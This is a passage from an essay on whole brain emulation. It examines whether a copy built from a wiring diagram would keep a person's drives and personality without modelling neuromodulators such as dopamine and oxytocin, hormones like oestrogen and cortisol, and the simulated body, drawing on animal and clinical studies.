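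One of his examples is the release of milk during breastfeeding. Every few minutes while the young suckle, certain neurons in the hypothalamus fire in a synchronised burst and send a pulse of the hormone oxytocin into the blood. This pattern is easy to describe, but researchers took decades to reproduce it from the properties of individual neurons, even though the cells were unusually accessible and everybody knew what the model was supposed to do. The neurons turned out to coordinate by releasing chemicals from their dendrites, the branches that textbooks treat as inputs.

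Another example is taste aversion. An animal that feels sick a few hours after eating something new learns to avoid it. In one proposed mechanism, the taste starts two molecular processes in neurons of the insular cortex, one fading after about three hours and the other after about eight, which presumably lets the brain link the later nausea to the taste. Researchers who assumed that a neuron's behaviour depends only on the last few seconds would collect data that made no sense. Byrnes also mentions three-way synapses in the thalamus, and receptors that can have almost any effect on a cell over almost any length of time. He suspects that the brain has about as many kinds of odd component as it has functional circuits, so that characterising the components would be no shortcut.

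He also quotes a history of neuroscience, which he says he hasn't checked, about a cluster of roughly thirty neurons that controls part of the gut in crabs and lobsters. According to that history, researchers still can't fully explain how the cluster produces its limited functions, despite decades of recording and modelling. Sandberg and Bostrom had cited the same cluster as one of the few networks whose models were not much simpler than the network itself.

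Byrnes worries most about a modeller whose emulation doesn't work. If the modeller doesn't know what a missing ingredient was for, he can't tell whether its absence explains the failure or whether something else is missing too. The problem is worse for personality, because errors can be harder to notice. A model that fails to produce milk pulses is plainly wrong, but an emulated woman who is a bit less curious than she used to be could seem fine to everyone who hadn't known her well.

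Byrnes quotes Robin Hanson, who took part in the 2007 workshop, for the opposing view. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson argues that evolution built the brain to process signals robustly, so the physical variables that carry them should be fairly well insulated from the cell's other activity. Artificial ears and eyes work because engineers could find the relevant signals and ignore the rest. He expects that within a thousand years at most we'll understand how brain cells encode and transform signals, and that emulating a whole brain will then be the same task at a larger scale.

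One reader of Byrnes's post agreed that the bottom-up route was far too expensive and proposed skipping the neuroscience. Researchers would record a mouse's behaviour in great detail, train an artificial neural network to control a virtual mouse in the same way, and later train another network to predict the first one's settings from brain scans. This might reproduce the traits that showed up in the recordings, but the mouse would start out as a simulation in the roadmap's sense, and might lack any traits the recordings missed. Another reader thought any high-level copy might leave out something subtle, and trusted only a model built from the bottom up. Byrnes admitted that he didn't know the details of the worm case, and that a researcher who had worked on emulating the worm was still hopeful about human emulation.

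Hanson's argument is a good reason to expect that an emulation can ignore much of the brain's biology, but it doesn't establish which parts. Oxytocin is a signal, as spikes are, so an emulation that kept every variable that evolved to carry information might include considerably more than the wiring diagram.

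## Neuromodulators and what a person is driven to do

Neuromodulators are the best-studied signals that a wiring diagram leaves out. Dopamine and serotonin are the most familiar, and neuropeptides such as oxytocin work in much the same way. Because many drugs that alter mood and appetite act on these chemicals, neuromodulators are an obvious place to look for what sets a person's drives.

Some patients who take drugs that act on neuromodulators start to want different things. Researchers can also switch on, block or edit neuromodulator systems in mice and voles and watch what changes. Nobody has yet compared two copies of one brain that differ only in their neuromodulators, though that comparison would be the most relevant to emulation.

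### How a modulator works

An ordinary neurotransmitter such as glutamate crosses a narrow gap between two neurons, acts on the second within milliseconds and disappears. *A unified model library maps how neuromodulation reshapes the excitability landscape* (Guarino, Carannante and Destexhe, 2025) lists how neuromodulators differ. Particular groups of neurons make them and send fibres widely through the nervous system, and their effects usually last longer.

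For example, clusters of neurons in the midbrain make dopamine, and each neuron has a fibre that branches through a large volume of tissue. When the neuron fires, it releases dopamine from many points along the fibre, and some of the dopamine diffuses through the fluid between cells before transporter proteins collect it. Any cell within range that has a dopamine receptor can respond, even if it shares no synapse with that neuron.

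Most modulator receptors start a chain of chemical reactions inside the cell rather than opening a channel directly. These reactions can change the cell's excitability, or how much input it needs before it fires. ModelDB's *Model Concept*, a page in a public archive of neuron models, notes that modulators frequently act on the leak of potassium through the membrane. When the leak shrinks, the same input brings the neuron closer to firing. The reactions can also change plasticity, meaning how readily synapses strengthen or weaken with use, so a brief pulse of dopamine can have effects that outlast it.

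A neuron's response to a neuromodulator depends on which receptors it has. In the striatum, a region that helps select actions, dopamine generally makes neurons with D1 receptors more excitable and neurons with D2 receptors less so. An ordinary electron microscope scan shows the shape and connections of both types, but not which receptor each neuron carries. Some neuromodulators also act through other cells, as noradrenaline does through astrocytes.

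### One wiring diagram, several behaviours

A simple equation shows how much this can matter. Suppose a group of neurons produces

output = max(0, g × (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …) − θ),

where each x is the activity of an input, each w is the strength of its connection, θ is the threshold for firing, and g is the gain, which modulators can raise or lower. A wiring diagram gives estimates of the w's and nothing else.

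Suppose a mouse smells food and a cat at the same time. The food smell sends a total input of 5 to a group of neurons that promotes feeding, and the cat smell sends 4 to a group that promotes hiding. Both groups have a threshold of 2, and the mouse does whatever the more active group promotes.

| State of the mouse | Gain, feeding | Gain, hiding | Output, feeding | Output, hiding | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
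| Calm | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | Eats |
| Alarmed | 1.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 4.0 | Hides |
| Alarmed and starving | 1.5 | 1.5 | 5.5 | 4.0 | Eats |
| Drowsy | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | Does neither |

The wiring is the same in every row. Temperament can be described the same way, as a gain that stays constant. If a timid mouse has a hiding gain of 1.3 even on a quiet day, its hiding group produces 3.2 and its feeding group 3.0, so it hides when most mice would eat. A copy of this mouse with the same wiring but average gains would not be timid.

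Real networks need not respond so smoothly. *It's about time*, a review that treats modulators as adjustable settings of brain networks, describes a simulation in which researchers gradually raised the gain. At intermediate levels of excitability, brain regions abruptly began to fire in synchrony. A small error in gain might therefore have a large effect in a network near such a jump and almost none in another.

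Guarino and colleagues tried to describe the effects of modulators on single neurons in one common form. They collected 30 voltage recordings from seven types of human and rodent neuron, some with one of five modulators and some with none. The original papers had published the recordings only as figures, so the team digitised them to recover the numbers. They then fitted a simple model neuron to each recording and kept the 16 best fits, because one recording does not determine a single set of parameters.

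The model neuron has a current that builds up as the cell becomes active and restrains its firing. Let s be how strongly voltage activates this current, τ how long the current lasts, and C the membrane's capacity to store charge. When s × τ is less than C, a slowly rising input makes the neuron start firing at a very low rate and speed up gradually. When s × τ is greater than C, the neuron stays silent and then jumps to a definite rate. Guarino and colleagues say that a modulator "switches" a neuron if it moves the neuron across this boundary and "scales" it if it only strengthens or weakens the neuron's existing behaviour. In human cortical neurons, serotonin, histamine and a drug that mimics acetylcholine moved the fitted models towards a switch, while noradrenaline reinforced the existing type of behaviour.

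Their conclusion that modulators have only these two effects is not very informative, because any change either crosses a given boundary or doesn't. The more useful finding is that the fitted parameters for each modulator formed a cluster separate from the unmodulated ones. This suggests that a modeller could represent a modulator as a characteristic shift in a few parameters, without tracking the chemistry behind it. However, the recordings come from neurons bathed in a drug, and they don't cover the effects of modulators on learning.

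### Learning from good and bad surprises

Dopamine's proposed role in learning comes from a branch of computer science called reinforcement learning. An agent keeps an estimate V(s) of how much reward it can expect from situation s. When it moves from s to a new situation s′ and receives reward r, it calculates a prediction error,

d = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards. It then moves V(s) a small step in the direction of d. If things went better than expected, d is positive and the estimate rises.

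Recordings from monkeys in the 1990s matched this pattern well. Dopamine neurons fired in a burst when the animal received juice it did not expect. Once the animal had learned that a signal came before the juice, the neurons fired at the signal instead of the juice, and they fell briefly silent if the juice failed to arrive. According to the standard proposal, the bursts and dips carry d to the striatum, where they strengthen or weaken the synapses that hold V. Dopamine also affects movement and how vigorously an animal pursues things, and researchers still dispute how much of its activity the equation explains.

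This gives a precise way for chemistry to alter what somebody wants. Suppose an agent learns at different rates from good and bad surprises, a₊ and a₋, and repeatedly plays a gamble that pays 1 with probability p and otherwise nothing. A win raises its estimate by a₊(1 − V) and a loss lowers it by a₋V. The estimate settles, on average, where these balance:

a₊p(1 − V) = a₋(1 − p)V, so V = a₊p / (a₊p + a₋(1 − p)).

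With p = 0.5 and equal learning rates, V is 0.50, the gamble's expected value. If a₊ is 20% higher than a₋, V is about 0.545. If the agent is also offered a sure reward of 0.52, it learns to value that reward at 0.52 whatever its learning rates, because a sure reward brings no surprises once the agent is used to it. The agent with equal rates therefore prefers the sure reward, and the one with the higher a₊ prefers the gamble.

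These numbers are illustrative, as is the next example, which shows why long shots are especially tempting for such an agent. In European roulette, a one-unit bet on a single number wins once in 37 spins on average and pays 36 units, including the stake, so it is worth 36/37, or about 0.97 units. An agent that learned equally from wins and losses would come to value the bet at slightly less than it costs and would stop. With a₊ 20% higher, the learned value is 36 × 1.2/(1.2 + 36), or about 1.16, so the agent would keep playing until its money ran out.

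One common suggestion for where a₊ and a₋ sit in the brain is that the D1 neurons of the striatum learn mainly from dopamine bursts and the D2 neurons mainly from dips. In that case, the ratio of a₊ to a₋ would depend partly on how many receptors of each kind these cells have. Suppose an emulation gave every cell of one type 20% too many of its receptors. On its first day the copy would still have the original's learned values, since those are stored in the synapses, and its new taste for gambling would appear only as it played. A person who knows the odds of roulette can overrule the urge to play, so the changed drive would not necessarily change the copy's habits.

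### Gambling and Parkinson's drugs

Parkinson's disease destroys dopamine neurons, and doctors often treat it with dopamine agonists, drugs that stimulate dopamine receptors directly. *Impulse control disorder in Parkinson's disease* (Varandas Rodrigues and Pereira, 2026), a short, non-systematic review, lists gambling, hypersexuality, impulsive shopping and binge-eating among the problems that researchers associate with these drugs.

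Binck, Pauly and colleagues (2020), in *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder*, assessed 470 patients in Luxembourg. Of the 253 who took agonists, 15.4% showed signs of an impulse-control disorder, against 6.9% of the 217 who did not. Among 156 patients followed for two years, the problems became more common in those on agonists. The measure was crude, a score of 1 or more on a single item of a rating scale. Doctors chose who received agonists, so those patients may have differed from the others in other ways. If the drug explains the whole gap, it caused about one extra case for every twelve people who took it.

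A Spanish study, *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson's disease with impulse control disorders*, found impulse control disorders in 12.7% of 613 patients with Parkinson's and 1.6% of 179 people without it. The risk rose with the dose of dopamine agonist, which makes the drug a more likely cause. Patients with these disorders were also more likely to have had them, or an impulsive personality, before they fell ill.

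Rates depend heavily on what researchers count. In *The Parkinson's Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, a European survey, about 45% of patients had at least one such behaviour. Binge-eating was the most common (23.2%), while only 4.2% gambled pathologically. Every behaviour was more common among people taking agonists than among those who had never taken them, and most were less common among those who had stopped. This fits the idea that the drive depends on current brain chemistry, though the survey compared different people rather than following the same people before and after.

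One plausible explanation follows from the learning model above. A drug that stimulates receptors continuously may blur the dips that signal a disappointing result, which would lower a₋ relative to a₊. Another is that the drug doesn't affect learning but makes temptations stronger. The studies here can't distinguish between these explanations.

An agonist starts to act without first rewiring the patient's brain, which matters for emulation because a person's wants can change considerably while her connections stay the same. But about 85% of patients on agonists in the Luxembourg sample showed no sign of a disorder, though the measure was blunt, so drives seem to tolerate a good deal of interference. The Spanish result also suggests that the effects of the same interference depend on what the person was already like. A copied brain with slightly wrong dopamine might behave the same way, although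 the comparison is imperfect because the disease has already damaged these patients' dopamine systems and the drugs partly make up for the loss.

### Antidepressants and personality

There is evidence that neuromodulators affect personality traits as well as drives such as gambling. Most of it concerns neuroticism, the tendency to feel anxious, low and irritable. Paroxetine is an antidepressant that keeps serotonin active for longer by blocking its reuptake. In 2009 Tang and colleagues argued, from a placebo-controlled trial in people with major depression, that paroxetine changes neuroticism and extraversion in a way that its effect on depression doesn't explain.

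Depressed people may describe themselves as anxious and withdrawn because they are depressed, so better questionnaire scores after recovery may only mean that they are back to normal. *Specific Pharmacological Effects of Paroxetine Comprise Psychological but Not Somatic Symptoms* (2016) found that neuroticism did overlap with psychological symptoms, with an average correlation of 0.32 at the start and 0.45 after eight weeks. But paroxetine still reduced neuroticism more than placebo did after the analysis controlled for three measures of those symptoms at once (p = 0.01). This makes a simple return to normal a less likely explanation, but doesn't rule it out. Symptom scales measure how somebody feels imperfectly, so controlling for them can leave some ordinary improvement in mood that could look like a change in personality.

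Giving such a drug to people who aren't depressed is a cleaner test. *Effect of Chronic Escitalopram versus Placebo on Personality Traits* describes a randomised trial in healthy relatives of depressed patients, in which escitalopram had no major direct effect on neuroticism. The researchers had expected them to be unusually neurotic, but the relatives' scores were low to medium, so the drug may have had little neuroticism to reduce. The trial also used a different drug from the study in depressed patients.

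In *Personality change in a trial of psilocybin therapy v. escitalopram treatment* (2023), depressed patients on escitalopram scored lower on neuroticism and impulsivity and higher on openness after six weeks. Neuroticism also fell in patients who had psilocybin therapy, by an estimated 0.63 compared with 0.38 for escitalopram. Both figures are changes from each group's own baseline, so recovery and patients' expectations could account for part of either.

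Changing serotonin signalling can shift depressed people's scores on a personality questionnaire within about two months, but no one has convincingly shown the same effect in healthy people. Whether the trait or only the mood has changed matters a lot to a psychiatrist but somewhat less to the maker of an emulation, because a copy stuck in a low mood by a serotonin error would seem like a different person to the person's family even if its traits were unchanged.

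### A thirsty brain

In animals, researchers can record brain activity while a drive changes. Allen, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Thirst regulates motivated behavior through modulation of brainwide neural population dynamics*, recorded from 23,881 neurons in 34 brain regions of 21 mice. Each mouse began a session thirsty. One odour meant that licking a spout would bring water, and another meant nothing. The mouse typically completed about 226 trials before it had drunk enough and stopped responding. The team then presented the same odours for several dozen more trials.

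In a thirsty mouse, the water odour set off activity that began in olfactory regions within about 150 milliseconds and reached every recorded region by about 300 milliseconds, before the first lick at 0.86 seconds. In a sated mouse, the same odour produced a weaker response that soon died away. Even before the odour arrived, spontaneous firing in 35% of the neurons varied with whether the mouse was thirsty.

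Allen and colleagues then made seven sated mice thirsty by using light to activate neurons in the subfornical organ, a small brain region involved in sensing the body's need for water. The mice went back to licking for water and stopped when the light went off. During the stimulation, resting activity rose again in 67% of the neurons where it had fallen as the mice drank, and fell in 71% of those where it had risen.

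The mouse behaved as if thirsty, but its brain activity only partly returned to the thirsty state. Activity in several regions, including parts of the frontal cortex, looked like that of a thirsty mouse, but activity in the medial prefrontal and retrosplenial cortex still looked like that of a sated one. Allen and colleagues suggest that these two regions may have access to information about recent drinking.

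This result is more about drives than modulators, because the light activated excitatory neurons and the electrodes recorded firing, not chemical release. Still, it shows that a small group of cells can set the starting point from which most of the brain responds. The simulated fly is silent at rest and has no such starting point. The result is also mildly encouraging, because an emulation might not need a record of how thirsty the person was when she was scanned. If the emulation reproduces the sensing neurons and their effects correctly, thirst should build up by itself, as long as something supplies the bodily signals these neurons detect.

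### Aggression that outlasts the fight

A mouse that has just fought another stays ready to fight for some time. *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state* (2023) describes what looks like the neural basis of this in a part of the hypothalamus that controls attack. Activity there persists between attacks and may represent how aggressive the mouse is. An attractor is a pattern of activity to which a network returns after a disturbance. A line attractor is a continuous row of such patterns, so activity can rest at any point along it, as a dimmer switch stays where it is set.

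In a toy model, let x be the mouse's level of aggression, and suppose the network passes on a fraction m of it at each step, so x(t+1) = m × x(t) plus any new provocation. Without new provocation, aggression stays constant if m is exactly 1, but halves in about 69 steps if m is 0.99 and in about 7 if m is 0.9. Holding a mood therefore requires m to be very close to 1, and an error that would hardly affect a reflex could make lasting aggression fade quickly.

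This persistence could come from recurrent connections, in which neurons excite each other in loops, or from a slow-acting chemical. In *A line attractor encoding a persistent internal state requires neuropeptide signaling*, Mountoufaris, Nair and colleagues (2024) tested the chemical explanation by using gene editing to disrupt receptors for oxytocin and vasopressin, a closely related peptide, in the relevant neurons of adult mice. The mice attacked less, the persistent activity shrank and the line attractor disappeared. But the neurons' overall activity and their tendency to respond differently to males and females or to particular behaviours fell only slightly.

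The last detail matters most for emulation. A modeller who left out these receptors and checked whether the right neurons responded to the right things at about the right rate would find little wrong. But the model would not reproduce how long the state lasts, and duration is a large part of what people mean when they call somebody hot-headed or resentful.

Wiring matters in this circuit too. *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state* (2024) reports experiments that stimulated the attractor neurons directly and found that they connect selectively to one another, so peptides and connections seem to produce the persistence together. *Encoding of female mating dynamics by a hypothalamic line attractor* describes another attractor that appears and disappears with the female's oestrous cycle, which suggests that hormones can reshape such states too. Its activity also scales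 with how receptive each female is, so this internal state corresponds to a difference between individuals. Much of this work comes from one group of collaborators. In their own 2025 review, *The neural computation of affective internal states in the hypothalamus*, Nair, Vinograd and colleagues write only that line attractors "may" encode the intensity and duration of such states.

### Voles that bond without the receptor

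Prairie voles are small rodents that form lasting pairs, and for decades they were the standard evidence that oxytocin makes animals attach to each other. *The prairie vole gut–brain–microbiota-axis*, a 2026 review, describes the classic experiments, in which infusing oxytocin into females' brains made them prefer a partner over a stranger, and adding a drug that blocks the oxytocin receptor prevented this. These results seem to suggest that an emulated vole without oxytocin receptors would not bond with its mate.

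Berendzen, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Oxytocin receptor is not required for social attachment in prairie voles*, used gene editing to create three lines of voles without the oxytocin receptor. They confirmed that a substance that normally binds to the receptor no longer bound anywhere in the voles' brains. They housed each vole with an unfamiliar mate for seven days, then let it choose between the mate and a stranger. Males and females from all three lines spent more time huddling with their mates than with strangers, much as normal voles do, and all except the males of one line were also hostile to strangers.

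However, vole mothers without the receptor had fewer surviving pups per litter, and their pups weighed less at weaning. The effect of removing the same receptor is far worse in mice, because the mothers release no milk and all the pups die.

Berendzen and colleagues offer several explanations for why their results conflict with earlier work. The drugs used in that work may have affected other receptors too. Oxytocin can also act through a vasopressin receptor, which the edited voles still had. Or the voles may have developed some other way to bond because they had lacked the receptor since conception. The team found no signs of compensation, such as higher levels of oxytocin or vasopressin, but could not rule out subtler changes.

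Whether a brain can compensate for a missing receptor is probably the main question for emulation. A vole that grows up without a receptor can adjust throughout its development. An emulation that omitted the receptor would lose it all at once, with adult connections that formed while it was present. That is closer to the experiments with blocking drugs, or to the adult mice that lost their aggressive state, than to the edited voles. But the voles are good evidence against attributing a motive to a single chemical. Mountoufaris and colleagues disrupted two receptors at once, and a person's attachment to her husband may likewise depend on several systems. If so, getting one of them somewhat wrong would do less harm than the drug studies suggest.

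### What a copy would have to store

If modulators matter, modellers must decide how much a scan has to record about them. They could measure the receptors on every cell, use one rule for each type of cell, or track only a few overall levels, such as the concentration of dopamine in a region. The totals below are rough illustrations that assume 86 billion neurons, 100 kinds of receptor and 3,000 types of cell.

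| What the model stores | Numbers needed | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Receptors on every neuron | 8.6 trillion | Little, if the measurements are accurate |
| One rule per cell type | 300,000 | Differences between people, and between cells of one type |
| A few levels per brain | A few dozen | Anything that depends on which cells respond |

Even the largest figure is small compared with the roughly 10¹⁴ parameters that Schons expects a human emulation to need. The obstacle is measurement, because current methods are far from able to stain a whole brain for a hundred different receptors.

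Global levels are attractive for models of large networks. In *a next generation neural mass model with neuromodulation*, for example, Angiolelli, Sales Carbonell and colleagues represent dopamine as a concentration that acts on whole populations of neurons with D1-type receptors. But a global level that moved every neuron's activity in the same direction could not have produced the changes seen in the thirsty mice. As they drank, 3,811 neurons raised their resting activity and 4,584 lowered it. The wiring could explain some of this, since exciting an inhibitory neuron quiets its targets, but even the simplest global model would still need the right wiring and the right receptors on the cells that start the process.

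Cell-type rules are better supported. The aggression experiment altered receptors in one genetically defined class of neurons, and the effect was specific. Guarino and colleagues built a library that amounts to a first draft of such rules, and their work also shows how a modeller might fill gaps. They had no recording of a human neuron under dopamine, so they estimated one from rodent data. For each parameter, they divided the rodent average with dopamine by the average without it, then multiplied the human value by that ratio. If the leak in a rodent neuron fell from 10 to 8, a human leak of 12 would become 9.6. One parameter had opposite signs in the two species, which made the ratio ambiguous. They tried two ways of handling it, and both made the human neuron fire more, but by different amounts. A rule like this may reproduce the direction of dopamine's effect in people but leave its size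 rather uncertain, and the size is what would distinguish a bold person from a timid one.

Averaging over the cells of one type might do less damage than it seems. Schneider, Itani and colleagues (2022), in *Neuromodulation Reduces Interindividual Variability of Neuronal Output*, studied one identifiable neuron in the cluster that controls part of the crab's gut. Its ion channels vary considerably from crab to crab, but adding a neuropeptide made its output more similar across animals. If modulators generally make differing cells behave more alike, a copy could get many individual channels wrong and still work. The doses were saturating, though, and natural doses may leave more of the differences.

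Population averages would also lose differences between people, which is a more serious loss. *Advancing insights into the neuroendocrine basis of socio-sexual interactions in mammals*, a 2026 review, notes that monogamous prairie voles have more oxytocin receptors in their reward circuits than montane voles, which don't pair off, and that genetic variation in the receptor influences attachment. A sensible compromise would be to use population rules for each cell type and correct them by measuring receptors in a sample of the person's cells of each type. This would take hundreds of thousands of numbers instead of trillions, and most of the lost detail would be variation among cells of the same type. The sampling would have to happen before or during the scan, because a scan that recorded only shapes and connections would not provide the data needed for the correction.

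## Hormones and the simulated body

Even a very detailed brain scan leaves out most of the body's hormone glands, including the thyroid, the adrenals, and the ovaries or testes. Their hormones affect how alert, irritable or interested in sex a person feels. An emulation would need some substitute for these glands, and its builders would have to decide how closely to imitate them. The relevant evidence comes from mice at known stages of their reproductive cycle and from small studies of patients and volunteers.

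### Two speeds of action

The tight lining of the brain's blood vessels keeps many chemicals in the blood from reaching neurons. Steroid hormones such as cortisol, oestrogen, progesterone and testosterone are small and dissolve in fat, so they pass through easily. Larger hormones such as insulin either need transporters to cross the lining or act in a few places where it is leaky. Others act on nerves in the gut that signal to the brain.

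Some hormone receptors sit on a neuron's surface and change its behaviour within seconds or minutes, much as a neuromodulator does. Others work inside the cell, where they attach to DNA and change which genes the cell uses. The resulting proteins take hours or days to build up, and their effects can outlast the hormone.

Inoue (2024), in *Hormonal and circuit mechanisms controlling female sexual behavior*, reviews evidence that the slow route is essential for at least one drive. Female mice accept males only around ovulation, every four to five days. Removing the ovaries stops this behaviour, and injections of oestrogen and progesterone restore it. The injections don't work well if a drug blocks protein production in the brain, so the hormones must cause cells to make proteins. Across four brain regions, researchers have found 1,415 genes whose activity depends on these hormones.

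An emulation that treated oestrogen as a dial for excitability would therefore capture only part of what it does.

### Connections that come and go

In *Periodic remodeling in a neural circuit governs timing of female sexual behavior* (2019), Inoue, Yang and colleagues traced the days when female mice are sexually receptive to a connection between two small regions of the hypothalamus. They used a virus to attach a fluorescent tag to a protein in the endings of the connecting nerve fibres, and found about three times as many endings around ovulation. Hormone injections produced the same increase in females without ovaries, and stimulating the fibres with light then produced a larger response in the neurons they reach. Goldman reports in *How estrogen cycles change female mice's (and possibly people's) brains* that the number of endings falls back as oestrogen falls, and that males given equivalent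 amounts of oestrogen show no such change.

Inhibiting this pathway made females less receptive. But the review *Neural and Hormonal Control of Sexual Behavior* notes that stimulating the neurons in females without the hormones did not produce the mating posture. Apparently these neurons can fire without producing the behaviour if hormones haven't prepared the circuit.

The same part of the hypothalamus contains the mating attractor that appears and disappears with the estrous cycle. Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding of female mating dynamics by a hypothalamic line attractor*, recorded from the same neurons in four mice, each on one receptive day and two unreceptive days. On receptive days, the slowest pattern of activity in their fitted model took roughly 3.7 times as long to fade as the next slowest, so arousal could build up and persist through pauses in mating. On unreceptive days,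 the two faded at about the same rate, and activity jumped when the male approached and then fell back to a resting point. The neurons' average response to a male did not differ between receptive and unreceptive days, much as overall activity barely fell in the mice with disrupted peptide receptors.

Removing the ovaries abolished the attractor, and hormones restored it. In a separate group of six mice, activity along the attractor accounted for 62% of the variation in how much time females spent accepting the male. That figure comes from 50 trials, so it mixes differences between animals with differences between days.

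### A scan taken on one day

Suppose a laboratory scans a female mouse two days before ovulation. An accurate connectome would show about a third of the endings that this pathway would have on her receptive day. If the emulation's connections can't change in response to hormones, the emulated mouse will be unreceptive for as long as it runs. If the laboratory scans her on the receptive day instead, such an emulation will permanently keep the extra endings, which normally last about a day.

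A simple rule could repair this. Let N be the number of endings and N* the number that suits the current hormone level, say 100 when hormones are low and 300 when they are high. Each day, N moves a fraction k of the way towards N*:

N(t+1) = N(t) + k × (N* − N(t)).

If two copies have the same hormones but one starts with 100 endings and the other with 300, the gap between them is multiplied by 1 − k each day. If k is 0.7, the gap of 200 falls to 60 after one day and to less than one ending after five. The day of the scan therefore hardly matters after the first cycle if the emulation includes the rule, but without the rule the error from the scan day never goes away.

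The values of k and N* would have to come from other mice, so the copy would get a typical cycle instead of her own. Endings are only part of what changes. Yin et al. found that the excitability of closely related neurons varies strongly over the cycle, and a scan that shows only structure would not record that.

These results don't transfer directly to women. Goldman notes that human sexual behaviour doesn't depend on ovulation as a mouse's does, and nobody has located the tiny target region in the human brain. Still, Inoue reports that ovarian hormones remodel connections in many parts of the brain, so it would be surprising if they had no effect on the human brain's wiring.

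### The same hormones in different women

Premenstrual dysphoric disorder (PMDD) causes severe low mood or irritability in the days before a period. *Exposure to a change in ovarian steroid levels* (Schmidt, Martinez and colleagues, 2017) tested whether these symptoms were caused by the level of ovarian hormones or by a change in that level. Twenty-two women with PMDD took leuprolide, a drug that stops the ovaries producing hormones. Twelve whose symptoms went away then took a placebo for a month, followed by three months of steady oestradiol (the main form of oestrogen) and progesterone.

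Psychiatric News (2017) reported that some symptoms came back in the first month. In the following months, when the hormones were still present but stable, symptom severity did not differ significantly. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that the change in hormone levels triggers a temporary state with a kind of half-life.

We can describe this with two quantities, the hormone level H and the level A to which the brain has adjusted. Suppose symptoms depend on the gap, H − A, and A moves halfway to H every ten days. If H rises once and stays there, the gap falls to an eighth of its original size after thirty days. If H rises and falls every month, A always lags behind. Two copies of one woman could thus have the same average hormone level, but only the one whose level cycles would have a bad week every month. The ten days are only for illustration, and twelve women are too few to determine the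 real number.

Hormone levels alone don't explain who gets premenstrual dysphoric disorder (PMDD). *Subgenual cingulate resting regional cerebral blood flow in premenstrual dysphoric disorder* compared 20 women who had it with 43 who didn't. All took the same drug to suppress their ovaries and then received ovarian hormones one at a time. Their blood levels matched, but symptoms returned only in the women with PMDD. *Steroid Hormone Sensitivity in Reproductive Mood Disorders*, a review, likewise reports no consistent hormone abnormality in women with PMDD and attributes the disorder to an unusual response to normal hormone changes.

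An emulation therefore needs to reproduce a person's sensitivity to hormones as well as the hormones themselves. If a modeller supplied a woman's own monthly cycle to neurons with average sensitivity, her PMDD would probably disappear. The loss would resemble that of the lifelong worrier whose copy has average neurons. She might well be glad of the change, even though nobody had chosen it.

### Disease and treatment

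An underactive thyroid can leave people sluggish and low in mood, and an overactive one can make them restless and irritable. Treatment usually relieves much of this. Cushing's syndrome, in which the body makes too much cortisol, is harder to reconcile with treating hormones as an adjustable setting, because its psychological effects can persist after cortisol returns to normal.

Pivonello, Simeoli and colleagues (2015), in *Neuropsychiatric disorders in Cushing's syndrome*, list major depression, mania and anxiety among the syndrome's main psychiatric effects. These become less common once cortisol returns to normal, but the loss of brain volume at least partly remains. *Steroid alterations in Cushing's disease persist after remission* compared 37 patients, 15 of them in remission, with 21 people whose pituitary tumours made no hormones. The Cushing's patients scored 14 for depression and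 17 for stress, while the comparison group scored 7.5 and 8.5. Both groups had or had had a tumour, so a tumour diagnosis alone is unlikely to explain the difference. However, mood did not correlate with cortisol among the Cushing's patients.

One interpretation is that years of excess cortisol alter the brain in ways that persist after cortisol returns to normal. If so, a scan of a former patient's brain would carry some of the damage into the emulation, and simulating normal hormone levels would not undo it. But the study assessed each patient only once, so it can't show what they were like before they fell ill.

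Evidence about lasting traits is weaker. In acromegaly, the body makes too much growth hormone. *Personality Traits and Physical Complaints in Patients With Acromegaly* found that patients, or some groups of them, were less open to experience, more agreeable and more introverted than published norms for healthy people. But an earlier study of 70 patients found a broadly similar personality profile in people with hormonally inactive pituitary tumours, which suggests that some of the profile comes from being ill. That study did link excess growth hormone to lower impulsiveness and less novelty seeking.

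### Wanting less and valuing less

These studies measured mood, drives and questionnaire traits, but not what patients thought was worth pursuing, so they can't show that hormones don't affect values. But everyday experience suggests that moods and drives can change while values stay the same. A woman who is furious with her children for a few days each month usually doesn't conclude that she has stopped caring about them, and may apologise afterwards.

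Appetite drugs are a cleaner example. The gut releases a hormone called GLP-1 after a meal, and drugs that imitate it, such as semaglutide, reduce hunger. Researchers have also tried them against alcohol cravings, with mixed early results. Someone who takes such a drug has usually already decided to eat less. The drug weakens her hunger but leaves her values roughly unchanged, so her behaviour comes closer to them.

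The same chemical change could be a serious loss to an emulation that nobody had consulted. An emulated chef with too much simulated GLP-1 might still say that food was the great interest of his life but have no motivation to eat lunch. His friends would think something was wrong with him, and he would probably agree. This kind of fault is at least noticeable, because he still holds the old value and it conflicts with his new drive.

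### How much body to simulate

Sandberg and Bostrom list "brain-centredness" among the assumptions behind emulation, meaning that accurate behaviour requires modelling the brain and only some parts of the body. They accept that the model must include some body chemistry, since hormones, nutrients, salts and possibly immune signals reach the brain. In 2008 they estimated that the human body contains 2,000 to 2,500 relevant compounds. Most of these change no faster than about once a second, and Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that modelling them would be simple compared with modelling neurons.

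The Human Metabolome Database, a catalogue of chemicals in the human body, grew about a hundredfold, from 2,180 entries when it opened in 2007 to 217,920 by 2021 (Wishart, Guo and colleagues, 2021, *HMDB 5.0*). This is less alarming than it sounds, because the latest additions include about 93,000 compounds from two families of fats, and the database classes most of the new fats as expected to exist but not directly measured. Sandberg and Bostrom were also interested mainly in substances that can enter the brain.

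Even the full list would take little computation. A model that tracked all 217,920 compounds in 100 parts of the body, with 1,000 operations per compound in each part and ten updates a second, would need about 2 × 10¹¹ operations per second. The roadmap estimates 10²² for a brain at level 5. It would be harder to find out how quickly a particular person's organs make and break down each substance. Proteins would add to the work, and Sandberg and Bostrom cite an estimate of 650,000 interactions between them.

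They also distinguish two standards for a simulated body. An adequate body gives the emulation enough information of the right kind to function and act, while a convincing one feels nearly or wholly indistinguishable from the original. They think early emulations need only an adequate body, with simple hormone and nutrient models if the emulation should respond realistically to hunger.

Neither standard guarantees that a person's motives survive. An emulation in an adequate body could walk and talk without ever feeling hungry. A convincing body might also fall short, because people often misjudge gradual hormonal changes in themselves. If the simulated thyroid ran slightly low, a man might feel much as usual while his wife noticed that he no longer suggested going out.

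### Whether a mind without a body would go mad

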